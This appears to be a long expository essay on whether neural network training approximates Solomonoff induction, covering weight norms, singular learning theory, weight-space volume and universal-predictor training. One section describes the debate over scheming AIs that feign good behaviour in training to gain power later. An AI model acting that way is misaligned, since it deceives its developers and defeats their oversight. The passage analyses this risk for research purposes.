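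These results give upper and lower bounds on the smallest possible R in terms of circuit size, but the bounds are far apart. Translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a learner that minimised R might therefore find a circuit with a million gates when 1,000 would do. Jacot suspects that the gap is this large only for circuits with very irregular intermediate steps, and he gets much closer bounds for compositions of smooth functions. His norm is also infinite for discontinuous functions, including a jump from 0 to 1, which a tiny circuit can compute.

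Jacot does not prove that gradient descent comes close to minimising such a norm, and leaves this for future work. Any such proof would have to exclude the parity of a hidden subset of the inputs, because a small circuit can compute it but gradient descent gets almost no signal from it.

### Looped networks and programs

A circuit performs each operation once, while a program can repeat an instruction as often as necessary. A network can repeat operations too if it applies the same block of layers again and again. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat studies transformers that work this way. After each pass, the network adds a blank position to its context, which gives it a growing memory. Two neurons determine whether it outputs a symbol and whether it stops.

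Such a network is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. Musat stores one cell of the tape at each position in the transformer's context, and stores the machine's internal state at the position of the cell it is currently on. On each pass, attention lets every position read from its neighbours, and the other neurons apply the rules. The machine moves at most one cell per pass and the context grows by one position per pass, so the tape never runs out. The construction needs only weights of −1, 0 and 1.

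In the theorem, every weight is a multiple of δ, up to a fixed maximum. Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of |w|^p, divided by δ^p, for a looped transformer that computes f. If all the non-zero weights have the smallest size, this sum is simply the number of them. Musat proves that

N(f) ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof first shows that N can't be much smaller than this, by turning any network into a program.

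1. Remove every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weight. If the network has N non-zero weights, about N neurons remain at most.
2. Go through the tables of weights row by row and record how many non-zero weights each row contains. This takes a few bits per weight.
3. For each non-zero weight, record its column, which takes about log2 N bits, and its value, which takes a few more.
4. Add a program of fixed length that reads the list and simulates the network.

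The result is a program for f about N · log2 N bits long, plus a few bits per weight. K(f) can't be greater than this length, so N is at least about K(f)/log2 K(f).

Musat then shows that N doesn't have to be much larger, by storing an arbitrary program in a network. He encodes the program in the positions of the non-zero weights, because storing one bit per weight could take as many non-zero weights as the program has bits. If k of the b × b weights in a square table are non-zero, their positions can encode at least k · log2(b²/k) bits. The network reads the table one entry per pass, keeping track of the row and column, which takes only about 11b more weights. The network then writes the program into its context and runs it by simulating the reference machine.

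So most of the information is in the wiring. A weight's value holds only a few bits, while its position can hold many more.

Suppose K is 1,000,000 bits and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Since log2 of a million is about 20, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, or one for about every 20 bits of K. Each column number in the list of weights takes 15.6 bits, which leaves about 4 bits per weight for everything else.

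Storing a program of a million bits takes many more weights than the formula estimates. Musat's choice of table has about 2,500 rows and columns and needs about 375,000 non-zero weights. A table with 4,000 rows and columns would need only about 117,000, plus 44,000 to read it, but the total is still three times the estimate. The ratio of the weights needed to the estimate approaches 1 very slowly. Even for a program of 2^100 bits, far more than any computer could store, Musat's table would need about a third more weights than the formula gives.

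Musat uses the theorem to derive a bound on error for new data that does not depend on the size of the network. If a network fits all its training examples, its error rate on new ones is very probably at most about (N · log2 N + a multiple of N) / (the number of training examples). With N = 50,000 and 100 million training examples, the N · log2 N term contributes 0.8% to the bound.

He also concludes that weight decay is, in principle, an optimal compressor. Suppose training minimises the bits needed to encode the labels plus λ times the norm. At the global minimum, the total bits for the labels and the program that predicts them are close to the smallest possible total, with the ratio approaching 1 for very complex tasks. But λ has to match the task. The penalty for each weight of the smallest size should be about 10 bits if the smallest possible total is 1,000 bits, and about 20 if it is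 a million. Also, two functions with nearly the same total can still make different predictions on new inputs.

### How far the correspondence goes

Musat's theorem concerns the network with the smallest norm, and gradient descent may not find it. No algorithm can always find it. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, calculate the smallest norm for each, and print the first string with N above a billion. But according to the theorem, the shortest program for such a string has about 35 billion bits, which is a contradiction. (If a billion is too small for the theorem to be accurate, a larger number will do.) The same argument shows that K is not computable.

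A ratio close to 1 is also compatible with large differences in probability. If one function has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and another 1,010,000, the universal prior favours the simpler one by a factor of 2^10,000, yet an error of about 1% in the correspondence between norm and K could reverse their order. We also can't use the theorem to identify a network's reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, which doesn't affect the ratio in the limit, so the theorem holds for every universal machine.

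Musat also considers whether random weights produce something like the universal prior, and his partial answer is that they don't. He draws the weights independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the chance that the norm stays below any fixed value goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever output anything, because a few non-zero weights scattered across a huge network rarely form a path from input to output. The universal prior, in contrast, gives every short program a fixed positive probability.

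This doesn't rule out a connection. A network with a large norm can still compute a simple function, so in the first case P(f) might still favour short programs. Musat leaves open both this question and what happens if the network's size is random.

Random weights also become less useful in the two-layer networks that correspond to formulas. For n inputs, 2^(n−1) hidden neurons are enough to express every function, and in a random network of that size, an average of about (4/3)^n / 2 of them are active on a given input. For 50 inputs this is about 880,000, so nearly every random network gives the same output for all inputs. The smallest norm for a function still equals the length of its shortest formula, but almost no random network has a norm that small.

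We could instead define a prior directly from the norm by giving each function a weight of β^(−N(f)), for some β greater than 1. Musat points out that the sum of these weights is infinite for every β, so we can't normalize them into probabilities. About 2^K functions have complexity K. At K = 1,000,000, each has an N of about 50,000, so with β = 1,000 each weighs about 2^(−500,000), and together they weigh about 2^500,000. A larger β only moves the problem to more complex functions, since K eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of K/log2 K. Weight decay with a fixed strength amounts to a prior of this kind, which is why λ has to grow with the complexity of the task.

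Musat's paper is a preprint. He reports using language models extensively to find related work and construct proofs, and to help write the appendices, and says he checked their output. The two reductions behind the main theorem are short enough to check by hand.

### Circuits, programs and running time

Unlike K, circuit size depends on running time. A circuit needs a separate gate for every operation, but a program can repeat a loop a trillion times, and writing down that number takes at most 40 bits.

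A small circuit always has a fairly short program. In a circuit of S gates, each gate has one of three types and takes inputs from at most two others, so describing each gate takes at most about log2(3S²) bits. For 1,000 gates, this comes to about 21,500 bits, plus the length of a fixed program that simulates circuits.

But a short program may need an enormous circuit. For example, a short program can scramble a long input by a fixed rule, as cryptographic hash functions do, and repeat this a trillion times. The obvious circuit for this program contains a trillion copies of the circuit for one round, and nobody knows a shortcut for a good scrambling rule. According to Jacot, learning by choosing the smallest circuit that fits the data works nearly as well as choosing the shortest program, except on tasks where the program's running time is much greater than its length.

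A network with a fixed number of layers is limited in the same way as a circuit, so a prior that accounts for running time is a better ideal for it than the universal prior.

The best-known example is the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. In a simplified form, a program with l bits that takes t steps to produce the data has a weight of

2^(−l) / t.

Doubling the running time therefore has the same effect as adding one bit to the program. Schmidhuber's own definition penalises length more heavily but treats time in the same way. Levin had already combined program length l and running time t in the 1970s, in a measure of complexity equal to the smallest value of l + log2 t.

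The speed prior gives very slow programs so little weight that we can ignore them and still calculate the prior to any desired accuracy. By Putnam's argument, it therefore can't learn every computable pattern. It makes at most l + log2 t wrong guesses, where l is the length of the correct program and t is the time that program takes to produce the data so far. If the program needs n² steps to produce n bits, log2 t is only about 40 after a million bits, and the speed prior learns the pattern almost as quickly as the universal prior would. If the program needs 2^n steps, log2 t equals n, and the bound is useless because no predictor can make more than n mistakes on n bits.

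Other priors limit time more strictly. Bushnaq's bounded ideal gives no weight to programs that exceed a fixed number of steps. A circuit prior weights a function by the number of bits needed to describe its smallest circuit. The table compares the penalties, in bits, for a 1,000-bit program, assuming that the program is the shortest for its function and that the function's smallest circuit has one gate per step.

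| Running time | Universal prior | Speed prior (simplified) | Circuit prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,010 | about 21,500 |
| 1 million steps | 1,000 | 1,020 | about 41 million |
| 1 trillion steps | 1,000 | 1,040 | about 81 trillion |

The speed prior is far closer to the universal prior than to the circuit prior. It hardly penalises a program that takes a trillion steps, although no network with a fixed number of layers and a realistic size could run such a program. A strict time limit or a circuit prior is the better comparison for these networks.

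The circuit prior also penalizes repetition too heavily, because it counts every copy of a repeated part, while many networks store such a part only once. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every place in an image, and a transformer does the same at every position in a text. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps reuses its weights even more, since it runs all its layers again for each token it writes. Its layers still limit how much it can compute for one token, but the length of the whole computation depends on how many tokens it may write.

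## Does volume in weight space play the part of program length?

The theorems about weight norm compare a program's length with the smallest network that computes the same function. One can also compare program length with volume, the share of weight space in which a network computes the function. In 2024 Bushnaq used volume to argue that training a network is a rough approximation of Solomonoff's predictor:

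1. On a universal machine, a short program has many longer versions that do the same thing, because anything may follow the end of the program.
2. A network that computes a simple function does not need all its weights, so many of them can vary without changing the function.
3. Simple functions therefore fill much more of weight space than complex ones, just as short programs fill more of the space of programs.
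4. Training finds functions roughly in proportion to the volumes they fill.

The claim about programs follows from counting strings. Suppose all strings of 30 bits are equally likely, and a machine ignores everything after a marker that means "END". A description that takes 10 bits, including the marker, can have any of 2^20 endings, so its probability is 2^(−10). A 25-bit description has only 2^5 endings, so its probability is 2^(−25). Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) discuss such a machine in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* and point out that the bias depends on having room for ignored bits. If every string had to stop at the marker, each description would occur exactly once, and all descriptions would be equally likely under a uniform choice.

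### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Buzaglo and colleagues prove a version of the same claim for networks whose weights can take only Q values, one of which is zero. Suppose a narrow teacher network gives the right labels, and we draw every weight of a wider student network at random. With one hidden layer and no thresholds, the student computes the teacher's function if some of its neurons have the teacher's weights and all the others have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can then take any value.

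Suppose the teacher and student networks both have 10 inputs, and the teacher has 3 hidden neurons while the student has 100. Each weight takes one of four values, which is 2 bits per weight. To match the teacher, the student needs particular values for 30 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, and the other 970 are free. The teacher's function therefore has a probability of at least 2^(−260), although specifying the whole student takes 2,200 bits.

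This probability limits how many examples a learner needs. If the teacher's function has probability p, guess and check needs about 1/p random draws to find it. In effect, the method chooses from a list of about 1/p functions drawn before it saw the data, and a bad function on a short list is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. The theorem says that if the number of examples exceeds

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

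the network it finds has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For p = 2^(−260) and with ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 3,800 examples. A standard bound that counts every possible student would require about 31,000.

However, padding a network takes extra bits. A 10-bit program keeps a probability of 2^(−10) no matter how long the strings are, while each spare neuron needs a zero to switch it off. In the example, switching off the 97 spare neurons takes 194 of the 260 bits.

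In deeper networks, the number of parameters that need particular values depends on the architecture. Suppose each layer has 1,000 neurons in the student and 30 in the teacher. In an ordinary network, each of the 30 copied neurons must give zero weight to the 970 spare neurons in the previous layer, so about 30,000 weights per layer need particular values. If each neuron also has an adjustable number that scales its total input, setting that number and the threshold to zero switches the neuron off. Then only about 2,900 of the roughly one million parameters per layer need particular values. These counts give only lower bounds on the probability, because they leave out other ways of computing the same function.

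It is hard to tell whether real tasks have narrow teachers, because training a narrow network may fail even if a good setting of its weights exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match the test errors of two standard image classifiers on ImageNet, about 30% and 25%, if teachers with roughly 241,000 and 159,000 weights existed.

### The learning coefficient

If weights are continuous, an exact zero has probability zero, so we have to measure regions instead of counting settings. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which does this for Bayesian learners. Let V(ε) be the share of weight space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

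For example, suppose a network has two weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.0001.

- If both weights matter and the loss is w1² + w2², the low-loss region is a disc of radius 0.01. It fills about 0.0001 of the space (more exactly 0.00008), and λ is 1.
- If w2 is free and the loss is w1², the region is a strip that fills 0.01 of the space, and λ is 1/2.
- If the network multiplies its input by w1·w2 and the right output is always 0, the loss is proportional to (w1·w2)². Taking it as equal, the region is a cross along both axes that fills about 0.056 of the space. Here λ is still 1/2, but V(ε) has an extra factor that grows with log(1/ε).

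The centre of the cross is a singularity, a point where the low-loss weights do not form a smooth line or surface. The learning coefficient λ is half the number of weights if every weight matters independently, and each weight that can change without affecting the loss lowers λ by one half. 2λ therefore serves as an effective number of weights.

To see what λ does in learning, note that n examples can hardly distinguish between weights whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. The weights that remain plausible fill a share of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this share is λ log n. Watanabe proved that the Bayesian free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the data, is

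F = n·L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where L is the loss per example at the best weights. The whole number m, the multiplicity, accounts for extra logarithmic factors like the one for the cross, where m is 2.

The posterior favours regions with low free energy, so it balances fit against λ. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50, while region B has a loss of 0.101 and a λ of 20. With 10,000 examples, A's better fit lowers its free energy by 10 relative to B's, but its larger λ raises it by about 276, so nearly all the probability is in B. With a million examples, the two effects are 1,000 and about 414, so nearly all the probability is in A. The favoured region changes from B to A at around 390,000 examples.

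Program length has a similar trade-off with fit, but the learning coefficient λ is not itself a length. A program's length is fixed at K bits, while λ log n grows with n because more data make it worth specifying the weights more precisely. Program length corresponds better to the bounded term, which λ leaves out.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) combines both quantities in one bound on the universal prior M. Troiani and Murfet construct a program that uses random bits to choose weights from a network's prior and then to generate data from the network. No program can choose an exact real number, so this one starts with the whole of weight space and narrows it to smaller and smaller cells. Before generating item t, it shrinks the cell until the error in the logarithm of that item's probability is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or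 about 1.64, so the program gives any data the same probability as the Bayesian learner to within a factor of about 5.2.

Since M includes this program, M's total penalty is at most F plus a constant that accounts for the description of the network. So the universal prior predicts at least as well as a Bayesian neural network, up to that constant. But the same proof covers any computable statistical model that meets some mild conditions, including one built from polynomials, and it does not show that a network predicts as well as M.

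The existence of free directions also isn't enough to favour simple functions. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and threshold while halving its outgoing weights leaves any function unchanged, simple or complex. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet says that if this kind of symmetry were all there was, the theory would be a boring technicality. He thinks it matters because different regions of weight space have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

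### The volume around trained networks

Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose tried to measure such volumes in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from a trained network, move its weights in random directions, and record how far they can go before its predictions change by more than a small amount. From these distances they estimate the probability that random initial weights would fall in the surrounding region. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost all of the region's volume lies along the rare directions in which it extends far, so plain random sampling gives an estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small. They reduce this error by more often sampling flat directions, along which the predictions change slowly.

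For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits (39 bits per weight). But a file listing the weights at 32 bits each takes only about 1 billion bits. If the estimate is right, the function has a shorter description than the volume around the trained weights implies, so that volume is a poor measure of program length. The estimated probability may also be far too small, and they say it is unclear how close their figures are to the truth.

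Comparing two networks gave better evidence for the volume argument. One image classifier with 3.4 million weights was trained normally, and another was trained to fit the same photographs while doing badly on a separate set. The second generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was larger than the first's for much of training, but fell below it after about 30,000 steps, when the second network's performance on new images also became much worse.

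The measurements give less support to the idea that many weights are free. For Pythia, the volume grew roughly as the tolerance raised to half the number of weights, as we would expect if every weight mattered. Other researchers' measurements of the learning coefficient give smaller exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suspect their method explains the difference. They measure changes in the network's predictions instead of its training loss, and they weight the volume by the bell curve of the initial weights, which cuts off flat directions.

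### Does training reach the largest region?

Even if simple functions fill the most volume, training still has to find them. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Within a single valley of the loss, the weights settle much faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, which distorts the distribution. They find it more plausible that volume determines which valley the network ends up in.

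Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob raised a stronger objection when Bushnaq shared his argument with them, in the exchange published as *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*. Hänni compared training with evolution, which also proceeds by small changes and has difficulty producing wheels, although the idea of a wheel is simple. He also cited hidden parity, which gradient descent can't learn in practice.

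Vaintrob argued that training can only reach a final network through a series of learnable steps from a typical starting point. Training therefore favors efficient changes to what the network already computes over the most efficient solution overall. He thinks the solution with the largest volume is not learnable in any interesting real-world case, and that networks often learn a more modular one instead.

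Bushnaq agreed that what training can find matters a lot, and called his argument a simplified first approximation. But he denied that small steps must keep a learner close to where it started. What a learner already knows affects which problems it tries next, and it can learn better rules for choosing them. Someone who wants to build a car might first design one for an imaginary world where wheels turn without an engine, then adapt that design into a real one. This answer is reasonable for a learner that chooses its own problems. In ordinary training, however, engineers choose the data and the loss, so the reply does not show that gradient descent will get past such obstacles.

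The theorem about narrow teachers supports a better reply. Among the networks that fit the training data, the share that generalise badly shrinks exponentially as the data grow. With a 3-neuron teacher and 10,000 training examples, networks with an error above 5% almost certainly make up less than 10^(−22) of those that fit. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a training method can generalise badly only if it has a considerable chance of ending in this tiny set. That would be surprising on ordinary data, but it can happen with hidden parity, where a fairly narrow network can compute the function, yet gradient descent can memorise the examples without learning it.

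For most real tasks, only experiments can show how much this difference between the two methods matters. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland says that much of the work is testing whether the theory's predictions for Bayesian learners also hold for stochastic gradient descent. The theory may also describe the wrong regime for some Bayesian learners. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* describes a result in which no region around a singularity controls the free energy. Instead, to a first approximation, each neuron's incoming weights are a random draw from a fixed distribution.

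### From an analogy to a proof

Bushnaq later replaced part of the analogy with a proof about Bayesian learners. Choose a setting of the weights that predicts well, and let C be −log2 of the share of weight space that gives nearly the same probabilities on every possible input, within a tolerance of ε bits. After n examples, the Bayesian learner's total penalty exceeds that of the chosen setting by at most

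C + nε bits.

If the share is 2^(−1,000), the learner loses at most 1,000 bits, plus the tolerance for each example. C takes the place of program length in Solomonoff's bound. If C grew like λ log(1/ε) as the tolerance ε shrank, the best choice of ε would be proportional to λ/n, and the bound would contain the same λ log n term as the free energy. Whether C behaves like this in real networks is an open question.

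Matching on every possible input is a stricter requirement than any in the learning coefficient, which depends only on average loss over data like the training data. In the earlier example of boats photographed on water, weights that detect boats and weights that detect water both have a low loss, so one cannot tell from the volume of the low-loss region which of the two a learner will prefer. Some critics therefore argue that singular learning theory reveals little about the details of inductive bias, even if its results are all correct. Bushnaq's bound also holds when new data differ from the training data, but C is larger because fewer weights meet the stricter requirement.

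To show that networks resemble programs, he would need a translation in each direction. He conjectures that a Bayesian learner that uses bounded programs does almost as well as one that uses network weights, with a penalty for describing the architecture in a program. He expects something like this to be true, and Troiani and Murfet's theorem is closely related. The other conjecture is that the learner that uses network weights does almost as well as the one that uses bounded programs, with a penalty for building the machine that runs those programs out of weights. If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be much like changing the reference machine.

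He could not prove the second conjecture for transformers because of their unused weights. The theorem about narrow teachers avoids this problem by setting weights to zero, but the penalty for this grows with the width of the network.

### Programs that tolerate errors

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, start instead from programs and give them continuous weights. They replace each entry in a Turing machine's table of rules with a probability distribution, so that a machine simulating the program sometimes misreads an entry. Ordinary programs are then single points in a continuous space. The low-loss region around a correct program depends on which misreadings would change its output. If every entry affects the output independently, the loss near the program is shaped like an ordinary bowl. If the effects overlap or the program corrects its own errors, the loss rises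 more slowly in some directions.

A simplified example shows how volume differs from length. Suppose a program has three entries, each with its own probability of being misread, and the loss is the square of the chance of a wrong output. For a tolerance of 0.0001, and ignoring constant factors, the volumes are as follows.

| What the output needs | Learning coefficient | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| One entry, with the other two unused | 1/2 | 0.01 |
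| A majority of three copies of one entry | 3/4 | 0.001 |
| All three entries | 3/2 | 0.000001 |

The last two programs are equally long, but the one that tolerates an error fills about a thousand times more of the space. Volume therefore increases with robustness as well as brevity. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge earlier used the padding argument to show that, in a sense, the learning coefficient is a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity in this setting. A short program then guarantees a small coefficient, but the converse does not hold.

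Murfet and Troiani also conclude that a Bayesian learner can prefer one program to another even if both compute the same function. Zach Furman similarly distinguishes a network's weights from the effective program they implement, and that program from the function it computes. He does so in discussing his 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, which argues that deep learning does something like constructing programs automatically. An architecture is like a chip of general-purpose logic parts. Every configuration of the chip takes the same number of bits to specify, but the circuit that does the useful work may be tiny. Two networks that compute the same function through different effective programs can also change differently during further training, because their gradients differ.

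Furman presents the essay as a hypothesis that still needs a formal statement. He thinks there is a good chance that a Bayesian account based on random weights provides about 80% of the explanation. One exception is pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but random-looking outputs. They have some probability under random weights, but gradient descent will practically never find them. A commenter doubted the hypothesis because, if ordinary architectures came with a universal preference for simplicity, it would be hard to explain why the choice of architecture still affects generalisation so much.

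### What should a counting argument count?

One dispute in AI safety, about scheming, depends on whether we count functions or measure volumes. A scheming AI behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses two arguments for expecting this. The counting argument is that a great many long-term goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training, but its developers intended few of them, so most of the possible AIs that do well in training would be schemers. The simplicity argument is that, with so many goals available, some of those that lead to scheming are probably simpler than the intended one. Carlsmith thought this advantage was probably small, but he still put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are capable of it.

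In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. For example, among functions from seven bits to one, 2^64 still fit after 64 training examples, and only about one in 200 billion of those is right on at least 90% of the other 64 inputs. If counting functions were a good guide, trained networks would almost never generalise, but they often do.

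Evan Hubinger answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights, or programs, instead of functions. Very many functions memorise the training data and fail elsewhere, but that doesn't make them likely, because each needs a long description and fills little of weight space. He thinks an argument that counts weight settings or programs can still give some reason to expect scheming.

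The result then depends on how many bits each kind of AI takes to describe. Suppose 1,000 different goals would lead to scheming and each takes 20 bits to specify, while the intended goal takes 15. If each AI is weighted by 2^(−length), the schemers together are about 31 times as likely as an AI with the intended goal. But if scheming takes 12 extra bits for the machinery of planning and concealment, the AI with the intended goal is about 130 times as likely as all the schemers together.

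Nobody knows the actual volumes. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming. But their estimate for a small language model is more than a billion bits, with an unknown error, and 12 bits are enough to reverse the answer in this example. Even exact volumes would not answer the question if Hänni and Vaintrob are right, because training might not be able to reach the larger region.

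## Does pretraining bring a network closer to a universal predictor?

The prior over functions P(f) describes a network with random weights. A language model in everyday use has already been trained on a huge amount of text, and its weights stay fixed while it reads new text. It can still learn from what it reads, because each prediction depends on everything earlier in the context, the text the model takes in at once. For example, it can often use an invented word correctly after reading it three times. Researchers call this in-context learning.

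A pretrained model therefore has a second prior, over texts. If we multiply the probabilities it gives to each symbol of a text x, given the symbols before it, we get a probability ρ(x) for the whole text. The model's probability that the symbol a comes next is ρ(xa)/ρ(x), the same ratio that Solomonoff's predictor uses with M in place of ρ.

Pretraining shapes ρ by minimising the log loss, which is the −log2 penalty in the bound on M's prediction errors. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random from some list, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian mixture of these sources. For example, if half the training sequences are fair coin flips and the other half are all zeros, a perfectly trained network predicts as a Bayesian with those two hypotheses would. If the list contained every program, each weighted by 2^(−length), the mixture would be a universal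 prior. So how close a network comes to M depends on which mixture its training data define and how well training approximates that mixture.

### Language models as compressors

Any predictor can be used to compress data. Arithmetic coding uses a predictor ρ to store a text x in about −log2 ρ(x) bits, and anyone with the same predictor can recover x. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) used this to test how language models handle data unlike their training text. The test data were one gigabyte each of Wikipedia articles, greyscale patches of photographs, recorded speech and random data, all cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The models' weights were fixed, and the models carried no context from one piece to the next. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The methods in the first three rows were run on uncut files, which mostly suit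 them better.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2, a general-purpose method | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG, for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC, for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
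| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| Chinchilla, counting its weights | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 | 14,100.8 |

Chinchilla's rate of 8.3% on Wikipedia text is what a predictor would get by giving every correct byte a probability of about 63%. Its training data included Wikipedia, however, and may have included some of these articles. Images and speech are a better test because Chinchilla trained mainly on text, yet it compressed both better than the methods designed for them. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which do not match its table.) The compression rate also improved as the model processed more of each piece, so it was picking up regularities from the context. The small transformer, by contrast, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. The two models differ in both size and training data,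 so we can't tell which caused the gap.

However, PNG and FLAC mostly exploit local regularities, such as the similarity between neighbouring pixels or successive sound samples. Chinchilla's success shows that it can adapt to unfamiliar statistics. It gives little evidence about whether the model would find a longer program behind the data, and 2,048 bytes is little to infer one from.

The last row adds the weights to the compressed file. At two bytes per weight they take up 140 gigabytes, so one gigabyte of text becomes a file 140 times its original size. Chinchilla saves about 0.147 gigabytes more than LZMA2 on each gigabyte of Wikipedia, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text before the savings equaled the size of its weights. Sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the weights by both training the same network from scratch while they transmit the data. The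 compressed size then includes only the training script and the losses along the way. Delétang and colleagues did not do this because it would have taken a great deal of compute with their models.

Whether to count Chinchilla's weights depends on what the reader of the compressed file already has. If Chinchilla is installed, the weights add nothing to the description, and if not, they add 140 gigabytes. The 8.3% figure measures description length on a reference machine with Chinchilla built in.

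### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences generated by random programs rather than on human text, so that the ideal predictor for the data would approximate M.

Grau-Moya and colleagues used BrainPhoque, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck, as their reference machine. Its seven instructions move a pointer along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, jump to another part of the program, or write the current number to the output. They ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 output symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained transformers, LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network, each in three sizes. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128.

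Larger networks predicted the programs' output better, and predictions were worse for longer programs. Nobody can calculate the ideal loss, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' loss with an upper bound on the ideal. They took the program that produced each sequence, deleted instructions that cancelled each other out, and used the prior probability of what remained. All the networks beat this bound, although they never saw the programs. But the bound is loose, since a much shorter program may produce the same output, and M adds up the contributions of all the programs that do. A network can therefore beat the bound and still be far from M.

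A simpler task allowed an exact comparison, because an efficient algorithm can compute the Bayesian mixture over variable-order Markov sources. In such a source, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of them matter depends on what they are. The largest transformer, trained on data of this kind, matched the mixture almost perfectly on sequences of 256 bits, the length it trained on. It failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, where LSTMs did much better, so it had not learned a method that works at any length.

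Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training on random programs helps with other data. Transformers trained only on BrainPhoque output became more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and LSTMs trained the same way transferred best to the Markov sources. This is some evidence that random programs contain generally useful patterns, though the gain on the algorithmic tasks was small.

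Most random programs do nothing interesting, so drawing their instructions by fair coin flips is wasteful. A different sampling distribution raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the result is still a universal prior, provided that the distribution is computable, gives every finite opening of a program some probability, and gives less and less probability to openings as they get longer. This prior is the ordinary universal prior of some other universal machine. An engineer who adjusts the sampling of programs is therefore choosing a reference machine, whose prior the network is then trained to approximate. Sterkenburg uses a similar result to argue against the idea that Solomonoff's theory supports Occam's razor.

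The proof that such training converges to M assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the mixture, and a learning algorithm that finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic and say they can't guarantee universality. Training on programs limited to 1,000 steps can at best teach the time-bounded version of the prior, and a network with a fixed number of layers may not learn even that.

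Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, replace the fixed sampling distribution with a second network. Both networks are transformers with the same architecture and start from random weights. In each round:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs.
2. A fixed universal machine runs them, with random bits as their input.
3. The learner takes one gradient step towards predicting their output.
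4. The generator receives a reward for programs from which the learner makes progress, which favours programs at the edge of what the learner can predict.

The generator also trains on its existing programs to avoid forgetting them, and on mutated versions to keep exploring. The aim is to test whether structure that arises without human data transfers to natural data.

If changing the sampling distribution amounts to changing the reference machine, then in self-play the machine changes from round to round and depends on the learner. A program brings no progress and no reward if the learner's architecture can't learn its output, however short the program is. The untrained network's inductive biases can therefore influence the prior it is supposed to acquire from the data.

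### What an imperfect copy guarantees

Suppose a network comes very close to a universal mixture without matching it exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives. They measure the network's imperfection by η, the number of bits by which its average log loss on a whole training sequence exceeds the lowest possible loss. Let w be the weight of a particular source in the mixture. The exact mixture's total penalty on data from that source exceeds the penalty of someone who knows the source by at most log2(1/w) bits. For the imperfect copy, the bound rises to about

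1.6 × (log2(1/w) + η/w).

The second term can be very large for a rare source. If w is one in a billion and η is 0.01 bits, the first term inside the brackets is about 30 bits and the second is 10 million bits.

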